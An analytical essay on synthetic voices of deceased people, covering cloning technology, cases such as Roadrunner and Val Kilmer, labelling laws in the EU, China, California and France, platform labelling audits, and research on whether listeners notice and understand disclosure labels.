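# Synthetic voices of deceased people and whether disclosure is an adequate safeguard

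## Cloned voices of the dead and the case for disclosure

A synthetic voice is speech that software generates. Voice cloning uses recordings of a person to generate speech in which they appear to say things they never said. The person does not have to be alive. Film studios have done this with dead actors, a documentary director with his dead subject, and parents with their dead son.

The most common safeguard is disclosure, which means telling the audience that the voice is synthetic, whether in a spoken statement, in a line in the credits or in some other way. A label is a disclosure that a person can see or hear with the content itself. Provenance data is stored in a file's metadata or in a watermark, where only machines read it. Labelling laws rely on disclosure, and it costs a producer almost nothing. Whether it is enough depends partly on what the technology can do.

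### From a recording to a voice

Sun, Yang and Lyu (2026), in *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection*, describe a typical cloning system as a chain of components. The first is a speaker encoder. It takes in a recording and puts out a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that describes the voice. The list is fairly short: two encoders that researchers used in 2021 to check a disputed recording from Haiti produced 256 and 1,024 numbers, according to Language Log's *Deep fake audio*. Engineers built most of these encoders for speaker recognition, where the job is to tell one speaker from another, as *An Exploration of ECAPA-TDNN and x-vector Speaker Representations in Zero-shot Multi-speaker TTS* (2025) points out. That explains what the numbers capture. To match a voice across many recordings, an encoder has to discard the words, which change, and keep the timbre, which mostly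 doesn't. (Some of the wording and background noise leaks through anyway.)

The acoustic model then takes the new text and the embedding and predicts how the speaker would sound reading it. Its output is usually a mel spectrogram, a map of how much energy the sound has at each frequency over time. Finally, a vocoder turns the spectrogram into a waveform that a loudspeaker can play.

Many newer systems replace the spectrogram with discrete codes, similar to a language model's tokens. The reference clip, a few seconds of the person talking, serves as a prompt, and the model continues in the same voice with different words. Engineers call this zero-shot cloning because the model doesn't need retraining for each new person. The older method, fine-tuning, trains the model further on one person's recordings and is still in use.

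Voice conversion starts with an actor speaking the line instead of with a text. One component extracts what the actor said, another tracks the pitch, and a conversion model combines both with the dead person's embedding before the vocoder produces the sound. The result has the dead person's timbre, but the actor supplied the words and the outline of the intonation.

Three seconds of audio is enough to clone a voice that software can recognise, and ten seconds gives a closer match. In *What Makes a Good Audio Prompt for Zero-Shot TTS?*, Turetzky and Adi (2026) cut clips of three, five and ten seconds from over 1,500 YouTube recordings and used them to clone voices with four openly available models. They scored each output by how closely its embedding matched that of genuine speech from the same recording, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. Three-second clips averaged 0.52 to 0.56, depending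 on the model, and ten-second clips averaged 0.62 to 0.66.

Other systems need no more than half a minute of reference audio, though they level off at different points. In *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models with a Single Zero-Initialised Layer* (2026), the gains from longer audio stop at about four seconds. Listeners in *MambaVoiceCloning* (2026) rated similarity at 3.87 with two seconds of audio and only slightly higher, at 4.03, with eight. The Turkish system in *Alania-2* (2026) does best with 20 to 30 seconds, and its instant mode performs very poorly with a full minute.

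People who knew a speaker know their pauses, emphasis and rises in pitch as well as their timbre. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Prompt Zero-Shot TTS*, varied the reference audio from 30 seconds to 30 minutes and found that the match in speaking rate, emphasis and intonation kept improving up to about ten minutes, while the timbre score barely moved. On these numbers, a voicemail greeting is enough to reproduce a dead parent's timbre, and a wedding speech or two would capture much of their manner of speaking. The recording has to be reasonably clean, because background noise only 12 decibels below the speech made the *Alania-2* model skip between 29 and 49 per cent of the words.

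Most of these scores come from software, so they don't show whether a widow would be convinced. The evidence on human listeners suggests that people are fairly easy to fool. Sun and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which participants took a commercial clone for the real speaker about 80 per cent of the time. When asked whether a voice was AI-generated, they were right about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. If listeners can't reliably identify a cloned voice, someone has to tell them, and this is the simplest reason for wanting disclosure.

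### Who makes the dead speak, and for whom

The uses fall into four groups, and disclosure has a different job in each.

Entertainment and advertising are the most visible uses of synthetic voices of the dead. Val Kilmer appears in about an hour of the three-hour film *As Deep as the Grave*, more than a year after his death. The makers rebuilt him from archive images, voice recordings and family material, as Sempere (2026) reports in *As deep as the grave*. The production company has just released a new clip, according to ABC News' *AI-generated Val Kilmer featured in new clip for upcoming film* (2026). Netflix is using a synthetic Gene Wilder for a reality show based on Willy Wonka, Tom's Guide reports in *Wait a minute. Strike that. Reverse it*. Producers often hold a licence from the estate, the heirs or representatives who manage a dead person's rights. Deception is a smaller worry here,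 since many viewers will know that the actor is dead and that the story is made up.

Documentaries are different because viewers take the soundtrack as a record. When they hear a voice reading a letter, they take it as evidence that the speaker once read the letter aloud.

People who listen to a dead relative's synthetic voice in private have usually ordered it themselves, so they learn nothing new from a label saying that it is synthetic. In *The Making of Digital Ghosts*, Spitale and Germani (2025) describe Chinese services that sell a moving, speaking avatar of a dead relative for as little as 20 yuan, about three dollars, and an American start-up, Eternos, that built an interactive version of a terminally ill man for his family. Some of these products are griefbots, systems that converse in the manner of the dead person.

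The last group is unauthorised public clips. Fans of the late Chinese singer Qiao Renliang made an AI avatar of him without asking his parents, who said that the video "exposed scars". In such cases, disclosure depends on whether a stranger chooses to add a label, and even a label wouldn't have resolved the parents' complaint.

A cloned voice can also reach a new audience. The parents of Joaquin Oliver, a student killed in the 2018 Parkland school shooting, first used a simulation of their son in private, to hear him again. In 2025 the journalist Jim Acosta interviewed the simulation in public as part of the parents' campaign for gun control. The parents already knew the voice was synthetic, but the new audience depended on being told.

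### *Roadrunner*

Morgan Neville's documentary *Roadrunner: A Film About Anthony Bourdain* made the cloning of dead people's voices a subject of public argument. It opened in July 2021, three years after Bourdain, a chef turned writer and television presenter, died by suicide. Neville assembled most of the narration from Bourdain's television, radio, podcast and audiobook recordings. No recording existed for three passages, so he gave a software company about a dozen hours of Bourdain's speech and had it build a model of his voice. These passages last forty-five seconds in total, and the film doesn't tell viewers that the voice in them is synthetic.

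The synthetic lines came to light because Helen Rosner of *The New Yorker* asked Neville how he had found a recording of Bourdain reading his own email. No such recording existed. In the scene, the artist David Choe starts to read the email aloud, and Bourdain's voice takes over. Bourdain says that his life "is sort of shit now" and that both men are successful, then asks Choe, "Are you happy?" Neville told Rosner that viewers probably couldn't pick out the other synthetic lines and were not going to find out, and said, "We can have a documentary-ethics panel about it later."

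The Los Angeles Times' *AI deepfakes of Anthony Bourdain's voice* (2021) considered it most important that almost no viewers had noticed the cloned voice in the film. In The Forward's *The dangerous disrespect of making Anthony Bourdain speak from the dead*, a critic who had wondered during the film whether someone had reconstructed the passage still concluded afterwards, "I was duped".

The dispute that followed mixed several complaints. One was about deception, and the critic Sean Burns tweeted that the affair told you "all you need to know about the ethics" of the people behind the film. Another was about permission. Neville told *Variety* that he had acted "with the blessing of his estate and literary agent", and told *GQ* that he had checked with Bourdain's widow. Ottavia Busia, from whom Bourdain had separated, replied on Twitter that she "certainly was NOT the one" who had said Bourdain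 would have been cool with it. *The Ethics of a Deepfake Anthony Bourdain Voice* (Rosner, 2021) gives a fuller and less damning account than her tweet. Busia remembered the idea coming up in an early conversation and believed that Neville thought he had everyone's approval; she had withdrawn from the project because it was too painful. Neville said that nobody had ever expressed reservations to him.

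His defenders pointed out that Bourdain had written every word. Jason Sheehan, who had reviewed the film for the American broadcaster NPR before the news broke, asked whether this was so different from Ken Burns having the actor Sam Waterston read Abraham Lincoln's letters in *The Civil War*. In *Artificial Intelligence Brought Anthony Bourdain's Voice Back To Life. Should It Have?*, Sheehan told Limbong that it would be a problem if Burns had made Lincoln praise the new Subaru. He found the cloned voice creepy but didn't think it was wrong. Rosner made the related point that anyone who shares their writing gives up control over how others will read it.

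Neville hasn't really recanted. In The Daily Beast's *Director Defends Resurrecting Anthony Bourdain With AI*, from February 2026, he compares the lines to an "Easter egg" and says Bourdain's friends all knew. He also says he hasn't used the technology in a documentary since, and he still hasn't identified the other two passages. The same article quotes Dominic Lees, an expert on AI in film, who says he can no longer watch a Neville documentary without thinking "You deliberately deceived me".

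A label would have fully resolved Lees's complaint and most likely Burns's, but not Busia's, since she was objecting to a claim about who had agreed. The Lincoln comparison depends on the fact that Bourdain wrote the lines, which the words "AI-generated voice" would leave out. Josh Liljenquist returns to the film in *Whose voice is a documentary asking us to hear?* (2026) and argues that a general notice about the use of AI gives viewers too little information when the words are genuine and the voice isn't. An ordinary label may lack source disclosure, a statement of where the words came from.

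### The case that disclosure is enough

The comparison with Waterston is the best argument that defenders of disclosure have. Few people think Burns wronged Lincoln or his descendants by hiring an actor. *The Civil War* put a stranger's voice on a dead man's private letters, which was acceptable because nobody mistook Waterston for Lincoln. *Postmortem avatars in grief therapy* (2026) makes a similar point about stage actors who play dead people, who routinely take liberties and have no duty to produce a perfect likeness. If these performances are acceptable because the audience knows they are performances, then a label telling listeners that a voice is synthetic should make that voice acceptable too.

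Stricter alternatives to disclosure also have drawbacks. A rule requiring the dead person's own consent would exclude nearly everyone who died before the technology existed. A veto for heirs would let families decide how historians and satirists may present a public figure. Such restrictions would probably block works like the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's synthetic film of Richard Nixon delivering the speech prepared for a failed moon landing. P'ng's *The Resurrection Will Not Be Televised* describes the film as part of a campaign to teach people about deepfakes. Mourners would also lose a possible source of comfort. Spitale and Germani suggest that for a person who stays aware of what the system is, talking to it may be comparable to writing letters to the dead, which many people find healing.

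Disclosure doesn't stop any of these people and requires only honesty about what the audience is hearing. It needn't spoil the work, either. Sam Gregory of the human-rights group Witness gave Rosner the example of *Welcome to Chechnya*, a 2020 documentary that swapped its subjects' faces to protect them and left a slight shimmer around their heads so that viewers could tell the faces had been changed.

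That is an attractive position. It protects audiences and still leaves room for art, history and grief. To get from there to the claim that disclosure is *enough*, a defender needs four premises:

1. The label reaches the listener.
2. The listener notices the label and understands it.
3. Knowing that the voice is synthetic removes its influence on the listener.
4. Misleading the audience is the only wrong at stake.

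If all four hold, a synthetic voice of a dead person needs no safeguard beyond an honest label. The following sections test each of them.

The first three form a sequence, and some listeners drop out at each step. If, for illustration, nine in ten listeners made it through each step, only about 73 in a hundred would end up informed and unaffected. A defender of disclosure can accept some loss, since no safeguard is perfect, and can try to reduce it with better labels.

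The fourth premise is that nobody has a complaint once nobody is fooled, and better labelling could not make it true. Qiao's parents had a complaint that didn't depend on anyone mistaking the avatar for their son. P'ng argues that fakes of the dead harm dignity and property. Spitale and Germani sympathise with mourners, but they list clear disclosure as only one of several requirements, alongside the dead person's intent and the family's stewardship.

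## What labels must say and how often they are applied

A label reaches a listener only if someone attaches it and it stays attached until the listener hears the voice. Until recently, both depended mostly on goodwill. The European Union, China and California now have labelling laws that cover audio. These laws bind different people and have different exceptions, but none requires anyone to tell the audience more than that the voice is artificial.

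### Three things a disclosure can state

A disclosure can identify a voice as synthetic, give the source of the words (source disclosure), and identify who authorised the use, if anyone did. The words may come from the dead person's recordings or writings, someone else's script, or a language model.

Suppose a podcast about a strike features the voice of a union leader who died in 2024, urging members to reject the employer's offer. The presenter accurately announces at the start that the voice is AI-generated. Listeners who hear and believe the announcement still can't tell from this whether the union leader wrote those sentences in a letter, the producer wrote them last week, or a language model generated them from his old speeches. If he wrote them, the clip is fair evidence of what he thought. If the producer did, it's evidence only of what the producer thinks he would have thought. Listeners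 also can't tell whether he agreed to this use of his voice before he died, his daughter agreed afterwards, or nobody sought permission.

European labels are not meant to answer these questions. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) is a voluntary set of measures that companies can follow to comply with the labelling law. It says that a label is meant to inform people of content's artificial origin, not to vouch for the content. It also encourages AI companies to add the name of the system, the company behind it and the time of generation to a file's metadata. A listener who read all of that would know which software generated the union leader's voice, but not who wrote his lines.

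The choice of icon comes a little closer to source disclosure. Certifico's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) reprints the Commission's rules for its three icons. One is for content that AI generated in full, with no human-made elements apart from the prompt. On a plain reading, a cloned voice reading out a genuine letter shouldn't carry that icon, because a human wrote the letter. But producers may use the basic "AI" icon for everything, so its presence doesn't show whether a human wrote the words. The rules also include a sample caption, "voices generated with", followed by the icon. That would have suited *Roadrunner* better than a general notice about AI, since it at least identifies which part of the film is artificial.

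Rules about authorisation are even rarer, though New York's former rule on dead performers provided for a credit stating that the use was unauthorised.

### The European duty

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, sets separate duties for providers, who develop AI systems and put them on the market, and deployers, who use those systems professionally. For *Roadrunner*, the software company that built the voice model would be the provider and the production company would be the deployer. Providers must put machine-readable marks in the content their systems generate. Deployers must tell the audience when content is a deepfake, and they can't rely on the provider's marks to do so. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), people must be able to see or hear the disclosure without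 special tools.

The code calls for a spoken disclaimer at the start of audio with no picture, according to the law firm DLA Piper's guide *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (2026). Dignited's *EU AI Act Now Requires Visible Labels on Deepfakes and AI-Generated Content* reports that the deployer also has to add an icon where there is a screen, as on a phone or a car dashboard, and that long or live programmes need spoken reminders. The guidelines support the reminders because an opening notice alone doesn't adequately inform people if they will foreseeably miss the beginning, as is practically always the case on the radio.

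Griefbots come under a separate part of Article 50. Providers of systems that converse with people must design them to make clear that the user is talking to an AI, no later than the start of the first conversation, unless this is obvious. The European Commission lists AI companions and avatars among the systems covered. The first premise is already close to true for mourners who ordered the voice themselves, even without a law.

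The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the EU adopted in 2026, gave providers until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks, but only for systems already on the market before 2 August. Deployers got no extension, but they don't have to label deepfakes that they generated before 2 August, so *Roadrunner* can stay as it is. The guidelines are stricter about written text, which needs a label if it is published after 2 August, however old it is. For deepfakes the Commission mentions only the date of generation, so a producer who cloned a voice in July 2026 for a film due out next year could argue that the voice needs no label.

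Fines for breaking these rules can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small companies. Signing the code is optional but makes compliance easier to demonstrate. The European Commission's (2026) list of signatories, updated on 18 November, has 266 names, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and the voice-cloning company Resemble.ai. Netflix and ElevenLabs, another large voice-cloning company, are not on the list, but they must still obey the law where it applies to them.

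### Whether the dead are "existing persons"

The AI Act defines a deepfake as AI-made or AI-altered media that "resembles existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. Taken literally, "existing persons" seems to exclude the dead, so a producer could argue that a clone of Anthony Bourdain's voice isn't a deepfake and needs no label.

The European Commission has closed most of that gap. Under its guidelines, content need only resemble someone who "exists, can plausibly exist or could have plausibly existed". The Commission gives "digital replicas of real or deceased actors" as an example of AI use that is likely to mislead an audience, and it counts films with replicas of "dead actors or other persons" as containing deepfakes. It reasons that the rule exists to prevent deception and impersonation. That seems right, since a listener who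 mistakes a clone for a recording is just as mistaken whether the speaker is alive or dead.

However, the guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. If someone challenges the Commission's reading, its weak point is probably its breadth. It also covers realistic people who never lived, which makes the word "existing" almost redundant. But a court could exclude invented people and still include the dead.

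The other half of the definition, that the content would falsely appear authentic, depends on what the audience expects. The Commission's example of deceased actors counts against any argument that a film with a synthetic Val Kilmer fools nobody because everyone knows he is dead. So does its instruction to consider the whole foreseeable audience, including children and others who may know less. Cloned voices for fictional characters in an audiobook are not deepfakes if nobody is misled about who is narrating. A human impressionist falls outside the Act altogether because no AI is involved.

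Elsewhere in the same guidelines, the Commission again excludes the dead when it reminds deployers to comply with data-protection law. The reminder applies to deepfakes that contain information about an identifiable person, and the Commission adds in brackets that the person must be alive. The labelling rule covers the voices of the dead for the benefit of listeners.

### Art, satire and private posts

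The EU sets a lighter disclosure duty for artistic, satirical and fictional works. Their makers must still disclose a deepfake, but may do so in a way that doesn't hamper the audience's enjoyment. DLA Piper lists end credits and exhibition notes as places to do this. End credits are hard to reconcile with the general rule that disclosure must come no later than first exposure, which the Commission says applies to creative works too. By the closing credits, viewers have already listened to the synthetic voice for an hour or more, and many leave before the credits. *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* (Garina, 2026) notes that there is no detailed guidance on what the lighter disclosure should look like.

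The lighter duty applies only if the work is *evidently* artistic, satirical or fictional. A feature film with a dead actor qualifies. Advertisements and documentaries may qualify, depending on the case, but the European Commission wants the ordinary label on works that are both informative and creative. A new documentary like *Roadrunner* would almost certainly be informative enough to need that label, and the obvious choice would be an on-screen caption while the voice is speaking.

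Private individuals are exempt from the deployer's duty entirely, which is probably the most important exception for the voices of the dead. Someone who clones a late parent's voice at home does not have to label it. Neither does someone who makes a deepfake in a personal capacity and posts it on social media, a case the Commission lists explicitly. Garina, working from the draft guidelines, thought the duty might apply to individuals who publish deepfakes on matters of public interest, but the final list of exempt uses contains no such qualification. A person who regularly earns money from the activity does count as a deployer, so a European fan who made an avatar like the one of Qiao Renliang would have to label it only if the channel brought in a regular income.

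### China, California and France

China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, go further. AI generation services must add both a perceptible label and hidden metadata. For audio, the perceptible label can be a spoken notice or a distinctive sound pattern at the start, at the end or at a suitable point in between, or a notice in the app's interface. Anyone who posts AI-generated content must declare it, including hobbyists, so a fan who posted the Qiao avatar today without declaring it would break the rules. Platforms must check files for metadata and add their own label, including a warning of *suspected* AI content if the metadata is missing but the file has other traces of AI generation. The measures contain no general exception for art or satire. A service may supply a file without the perceptible label if the user asks for it and accepts responsibility for labelling,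 but the service must then keep a record.

California took nearly the opposite approach. Its AI Transparency Act, which an amendment postponed to 2 August 2026, applies mainly to companies whose generative systems have more than a million monthly users. These companies must put hidden provenance data in images, video and audio, offer a free detection tool, and let users choose whether to add a label that people can see or hear. A producer who declines the label doesn't break the Act, so satirists hardly need an exception. The Act does exempt services that provide only films, television, games and similar material that users don't generate. From January 2027, large platforms must also show provenance data to their users.

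According to DLA Piper, Article 226-8 of France's Penal Code makes it a crime to distribute AI-generated content representing an identifiable person's image or words without that person's consent, unless the content is obviously artificial or the distributor expressly discloses that it is. A distributor without consent can therefore avoid prosecution under that article by stating that the content is artificial, and doesn't have to mention that nobody consented.

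### How often platforms apply labels

A requirement to label content doesn't ensure that platforms label it. The best evidence of how often they do comes from an October 2025 audit by Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception. Over three weeks, Indicator published 516 posts containing AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. All five companies had promised to label such content, but they labelled only 169 of the posts, or about a third. Pinterest did best, labelling 55 per cent. TikTok labelled only videos made with its own built-in tool, and Google and Meta regularly missed content from their own generators.

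The second audit, from March 2026, used more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports that LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67 per cent, YouTube roughly half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14 per cent. Whether a post was labelled depended on the tool that made it, the device used to upload it and the platform.

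AI Forensics looked at AI images that other people had posted and that appeared in search results. About half of that content on TikTok had a label. On Instagram, 23 per cent did, but the sample was only 13 posts, so that figure is weak evidence.

These rates weaken the first premise. If the first step in the earlier illustration works 67 per cent of the time instead of 90, the share of listeners who end up informed and unaffected falls from about 73 per cent to about 54. At Instagram's rate, it falls to about 12 per cent.

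A defender of disclosure could argue, with some justification, that this is an engineering problem. Every platform except Instagram improved between the two audits. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* (2026), a summary by a news industry standards body, reports that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled everything that came from OpenAI's models. Labelling works when the generator adds the right metadata and the platform reads it. Part of the problem in March was that Meta did not seem to be adding that metadata to images and videos from its own AI site. Both audits also predate the European duty.

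But the duty may not change these numbers much, because under the guidelines a platform that merely hosts other people's content isn't a deployer. The European Commission "strongly" encourages platforms to preserve marks and labels but does not require it. Separately, the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to reduce systemic risks, and one measure they may choose is to prominently mark deceptive media, including fakes made without AI.

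The audits also tested easier conditions than a cloned voice is likely to face. The files came from large companies that had promised to mark their output, and the auditor wasn't trying to hide anything. The files were also images and videos, so the audits give no labelling rate for synthetic speech on its own. That rate is probably lower, because people often lay a cloned voice over real photographs in an editing program, which then writes a new file that may not keep the original audio's marks.

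### How a voice loses its label

A producer can keep an icon in the corner of a video from start to finish, so a clip of any length will show it unless somebody crops the picture. A spoken disclaimer lasts only a few seconds, so an audio clip can easily leave it out. The icon rules that Certifico reprints require the icon to remain visible when people download or reshare the content, and an announcement at the start of a podcast can't do the equivalent.

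A listener to the union leader's podcast could extract the twenty seconds in which he tells members to reject the offer, leaving out the presenter's announcement. She could then put the clip over a photograph of him, export it from an editing app and upload it to a platform that compresses it. The provider attached signed metadata to the original audio, but DLA Piper explains that each program that handles a file may preserve the metadata, overwrite it or leave it unreadable. If another user plays the clip aloud and records it on a second phone, the recording captures the sound but none of the data that came with the file, a problem engineers call the analog hole.

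At that point only the watermark could remain, because it is part of the sound. The European Commission's code calls for providers to use both metadata and a watermark because no single technique is reliable enough. Watermarks can survive much ordinary handling, though cutting and format conversion may damage them. They are also inaudible, so somebody has to run a detector to find them. Different watermarks generally need different detectors, and a person with an unlabelled clip doesn't know which company's to try. Signatories of the code have until 2 February 2027 to make watermark detection work across companies.

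None of this helps a driver who hears the clip on the radio. Broadcast radio delivers the sound without the file's metadata, the driver can't safely read a screen even if there is one, and people who tune in halfway through miss anything said at the start. Podcasts are slightly better because a producer can put a label in the episode notes, but many listeners have their phone in a pocket and won't see it. Platforms can also have provenance data without showing it to users. Andy Parsons of Adobe, who helps lead the main industry standard for this data, told Indicator that many platforms read it and sometimes use it only internally.

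Producers could do more than the minimum by having a presenter repeat the notice immediately before each synthetic passage. This takes a few seconds and reaches most people who joined late, but the notice is lost if someone starts the clip one sentence later. Producers could also play a faint tone underneath the voice. Nobody could cut the tone out without cutting the speech, though someone might be able to filter it out. It would also be irritating to listen to, and none of the three labelling laws requires it.

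Some synthetic voices are never marked at all. Open-source AI systems have to comply with Article 50, but the European Commission exempts free and open-source components, including models, that aren't complete systems. Anyone with the skill to run an openly available cloning model at home can produce a voice with no metadata or watermark.

Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content* warns that if someone strips the marks from a deepfake and spreads it, it may be hard to work out who is liable and how to divide the blame along the supply chain. In the podcast example, the provider marked the file and the producer announced the synthetic voice, as the Act requires. The listener who cut the clip removed the only disclosure most people would have heard. But she used no AI and only passed on a voice others had made, so under the guidelines she isn't a deployer and had no duty to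 restore it.

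## Whether people notice and understand labels

The second premise is that people notice labels and understand them. Even a label that survives every upload and re-edit can fail because the listener misses it or misunderstands it. Researchers test this in several ways, and the results are easy to confuse. An eye-tracker shows whether someone looked at a label, and a question afterwards shows whether they remember it, but neither shows whether they understood it. Someone scrolling past a video of the dead union leader could look at the words "AI-generated", remember them the next day, and still believe that software wrote the speech, when the union leader had written it himself.

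### What listeners can tell without a label

Experiments suggest that people often can't hear that a voice is synthetic, at least when it is a stranger's, so it matters whether they notice the label.

The figures of 80 and 60 per cent that Sun and colleagues cite come from *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned the voices of 220 people with ElevenLabs' instant cloning service, using two recordings of each person. One group of 304 listeners, who had not been told that some voices might be artificial, heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking in both. The median listener answered "same" for 83 per cent of pairs containing a real voice and its clone, 100 per cent of pairs of real clips from one speaker, and 11 per cent of pairs from two different speakers with similar voices.

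The other 300 listeners heard two real and two AI-generated examples, then judged clips one at a time as real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 61 per cent of the clones but mistook 33 per cent of the real recordings for clones. The clips averaged only about five seconds, and people did somewhat better with longer and unscripted ones.

In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025), listeners were even less able to tell clones from real voices. Fifty British listeners heard 40 real voices and 40 clones, each speaking one sentence. They called 62 per cent of the real voices human and 58 per cent of the clones, a difference that could be due to chance. Another 50 listeners also heard AI voices that weren't modelled on anyone. They called only 39 per cent of those human, but 70 per cent of the clones and 72 per cent of the real voices.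 The researchers had removed breaths and hesitations from all the recordings, which probably helped the clones.

Whether listeners judged a real recording to be human also depended on the other voices in the test. When Lavan and colleagues mixed the 40 real voices with generic AI voices, listeners called 81 per cent of the real voices human, compared with 62 per cent when the same recordings were mixed with clones. If that holds outside the laboratory, good clones will also make people doubt real recordings of the dead.

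In *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026), 1,290 listeners judged the voices of 100 public figures. They mistook a clone and a real recording of the same person for two different people in 41 per cent of responses, but they made the same mistake with two genuine recordings in 31 per cent, so cloning itself accounts for only about ten percentage points. Most of these listeners hadn't recognised the speaker, and people are poor at matching unfamiliar voices anyway.

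Listening carefully may not help people much in detecting synthetic voices. Sun and colleagues report that in one large experiment, playing people examples of deepfakes beforehand improved their accuracy only slightly. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026), 22 people judged simulated scam calls and were right 37.5 per cent of the time. That sample is far too small to show that people do worse than guessing, and the AI voices weren't clones of anyone. The participants' explanations are more useful, because they show that people relied on pauses, filler words and signs of emotion, which the synthetic voices often had too.

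The dead person's family and friends might be better at telling a clone from the real voice, but the evidence on familiar voices is limited. López-Jareño, Romero and colleagues (2025), in *Perception of Audio Deepfakes in Spanish and Japanese*, played real and cloned interview clips of Spanish celebrities to 28 Spanish listeners. The listeners were right 77 per cent of the time when they knew the voice and 74 per cent when they didn't, not a significant difference. The paper also cites an earlier survey of 200 people, in which accuracy was about 50 per cent for unfamiliar voices and around 80 per cent for familiar ones. People who know a celebrity from television also know the voice much less well than a spouse would.

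*Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices* provides the closest evidence on how knowing a speaker affects listeners. Researchers cloned the voices of pairs of people who knew each other. Participants rated the clones of their own and their friends' voices as less trustworthy, attractive and competent than the recordings, or about the same. Strangers tended to rate the clones higher. The study didn't test whether listeners could detect a clone, but the difference in ratings suggests that people notice something in a friend's cloned voice that strangers don't.

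If knowing a person's voice makes it easier to spot a clone, the people best able to do so are often those who commissioned the clone or gave permission for it. Everyone else depends on the label. Someone watching a documentary also usually isn't listening for fakes, unlike study participants whom researchers asked to tell real voices from artificial ones.

### How many people see a label

The most direct evidence on AI labels comes from a small laboratory study, *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026), in which 40 people from a research campus read news articles while an eye-tracker recorded their gaze. In two of the three sessions, each article had a disclosure at the top, either one line or a short paragraph on how the newsroom had used AI. The researchers told participants to read the disclosure before the article, but in interviews six of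 the 40 said that in at least one session they hadn't noticed or hadn't read it.

Fifteen per cent of the participants either never saw the disclosure or saw it and skipped it, under nearly ideal conditions. Most were under 35 and rated their own knowledge of AI highly, and they were following instructions with nothing else to do. People reading the news on a train would probably miss more, though a sample of 40 can't show how many more. The figure also doesn't separate the people who never saw the disclosure from those who skipped it, and the two groups might need different remedies.

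Social media feeds are a harder test of whether people notice labels. In *Blending in or standing out?* (2025), 152 people, mostly young adults, scrolled through one of three mock Instagram feeds. They had at most 110 seconds for 29 posts, or less than four seconds per post if they reached the end. Eight posts were advertisements with the small "Sponsored" label that Instagram places near the account name. The researchers measured where people looked and for how long, so the results don't show what share of people noticed the label. On average, participants' eyes stopped five times on an advertisement and 6.5 times on an ordinary post. When an early glance at the label or at a button such as "shop now" changed how long people looked at other parts of the post, it usually shortened that time.

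The participants then watched replays of their own gaze and explained how they had recognised the advertisements. They mentioned the label 95 times, and the picture itself and how plainly it displayed a product 178 times. Some had noticed the label only late, and one said of an advertisement that appealed to them, "I did not even realize that it was advertising."

Besides the label, these viewers had several clues that they were seeing an advertisement, such as the product and a button for buying it. A good clone of Anthony Bourdain's voice lacks most such clues because it sounds like him. The main remaining clue is that he is dead, which helps only if listeners know this and can tell that the words don't come from an old recording. Viewers of *Roadrunner* couldn't tell the cloned lines from old recordings.

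Advertising researchers encountered this problem long before anyone labelled AI content. In 1998 Benway coined the term "banner blindness" for web users' habit of ignoring anything that looked like a banner advertisement, even if it wasn't one. Advertisers later moved to native advertising, which imitates the posts or articles around it and carries a small disclosure. *Blending in or standing out?* reviews several studies in which people still failed to recognise the labelled posts as advertising. Binford and colleagues, who studied political advertisements on Facebook in 2021, called this "invisible transparency".

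Defenders of disclosure can fairly object that advertisers had a strong incentive to keep those labels discreet, whereas a documentary-maker who wants viewers to know about a synthetic voice can put a large caption in the middle of the screen. But social media platforms decide where their own labels appear, and some put them where few people look. For most videos, YouTube places the label in the expanded description, which viewers have to open. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) quotes the company's promise to put a more prominent label on the video itself for sensitive topics such as health, news, elections and finance. Under that policy, a video in which a dead politician's voice endorses a candidate should get the prominent label, but a new song in a dead singer's voice probably wouldn't.

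*AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) found that AI labels were harder to see on Instagram than on TikTok. Instagram didn't display them in browsers, and elsewhere users often had to expand a post's description to find them. TikTok displayed its own labels on phones and in browsers, but it often hid the hashtags and captions in which creators disclosed their use of AI. A platform can therefore truthfully report that it labelled a post even if few viewers saw the label.

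### What people think a label means

The wording of a label affects what people understand. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) summarises research which found that people correctly associate "AI generated" and "AI manipulated" with AI, but take "deepfake" and "manipulated" to mean that someone intended to mislead them. The AI Act uses "deepfake" without implying that intent, so a family that put the law's term on a memorial video would seem to be admitting to deception.

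The label "AI-generated" misleads people in a different way, by making them overestimate how much the AI did. Prajod and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Altay and Gilardi, in which people were sceptical of headlines with that label even when the headlines were true or a human had written them. Altay and Gilardi concluded that people assumed the AI had done everything.

That assumption would be a serious problem for a cloned voice. Suppose *Roadrunner* had shown the words "AI-generated voice" while Bourdain's email to David Choe was playing. If viewers treat voices as they treat headlines, many would wrongly conclude from this accurate label that software had also composed the email, which Bourdain wrote himself. Nobody seems to have tested this with voices, and the word "voice" might be enough to prevent the mistake. Still, this is the best empirical argument for source disclosure, since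 a label identifying who wrote the words leaves viewers less to assume.

Some people seem to want labels to specify how much of the content AI made. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions*, surveyed 105 students about AI images, and 24 per cent wanted a label to make clear whether AI had made all or only part of an image. Several readers whom Prajod and colleagues interviewed found the one-line disclosures ambiguous about the AI's role, including one version which stated that an AI tool had added "an extra layer to the editing process". One reader doubted that their own mother would understand the disclosures.

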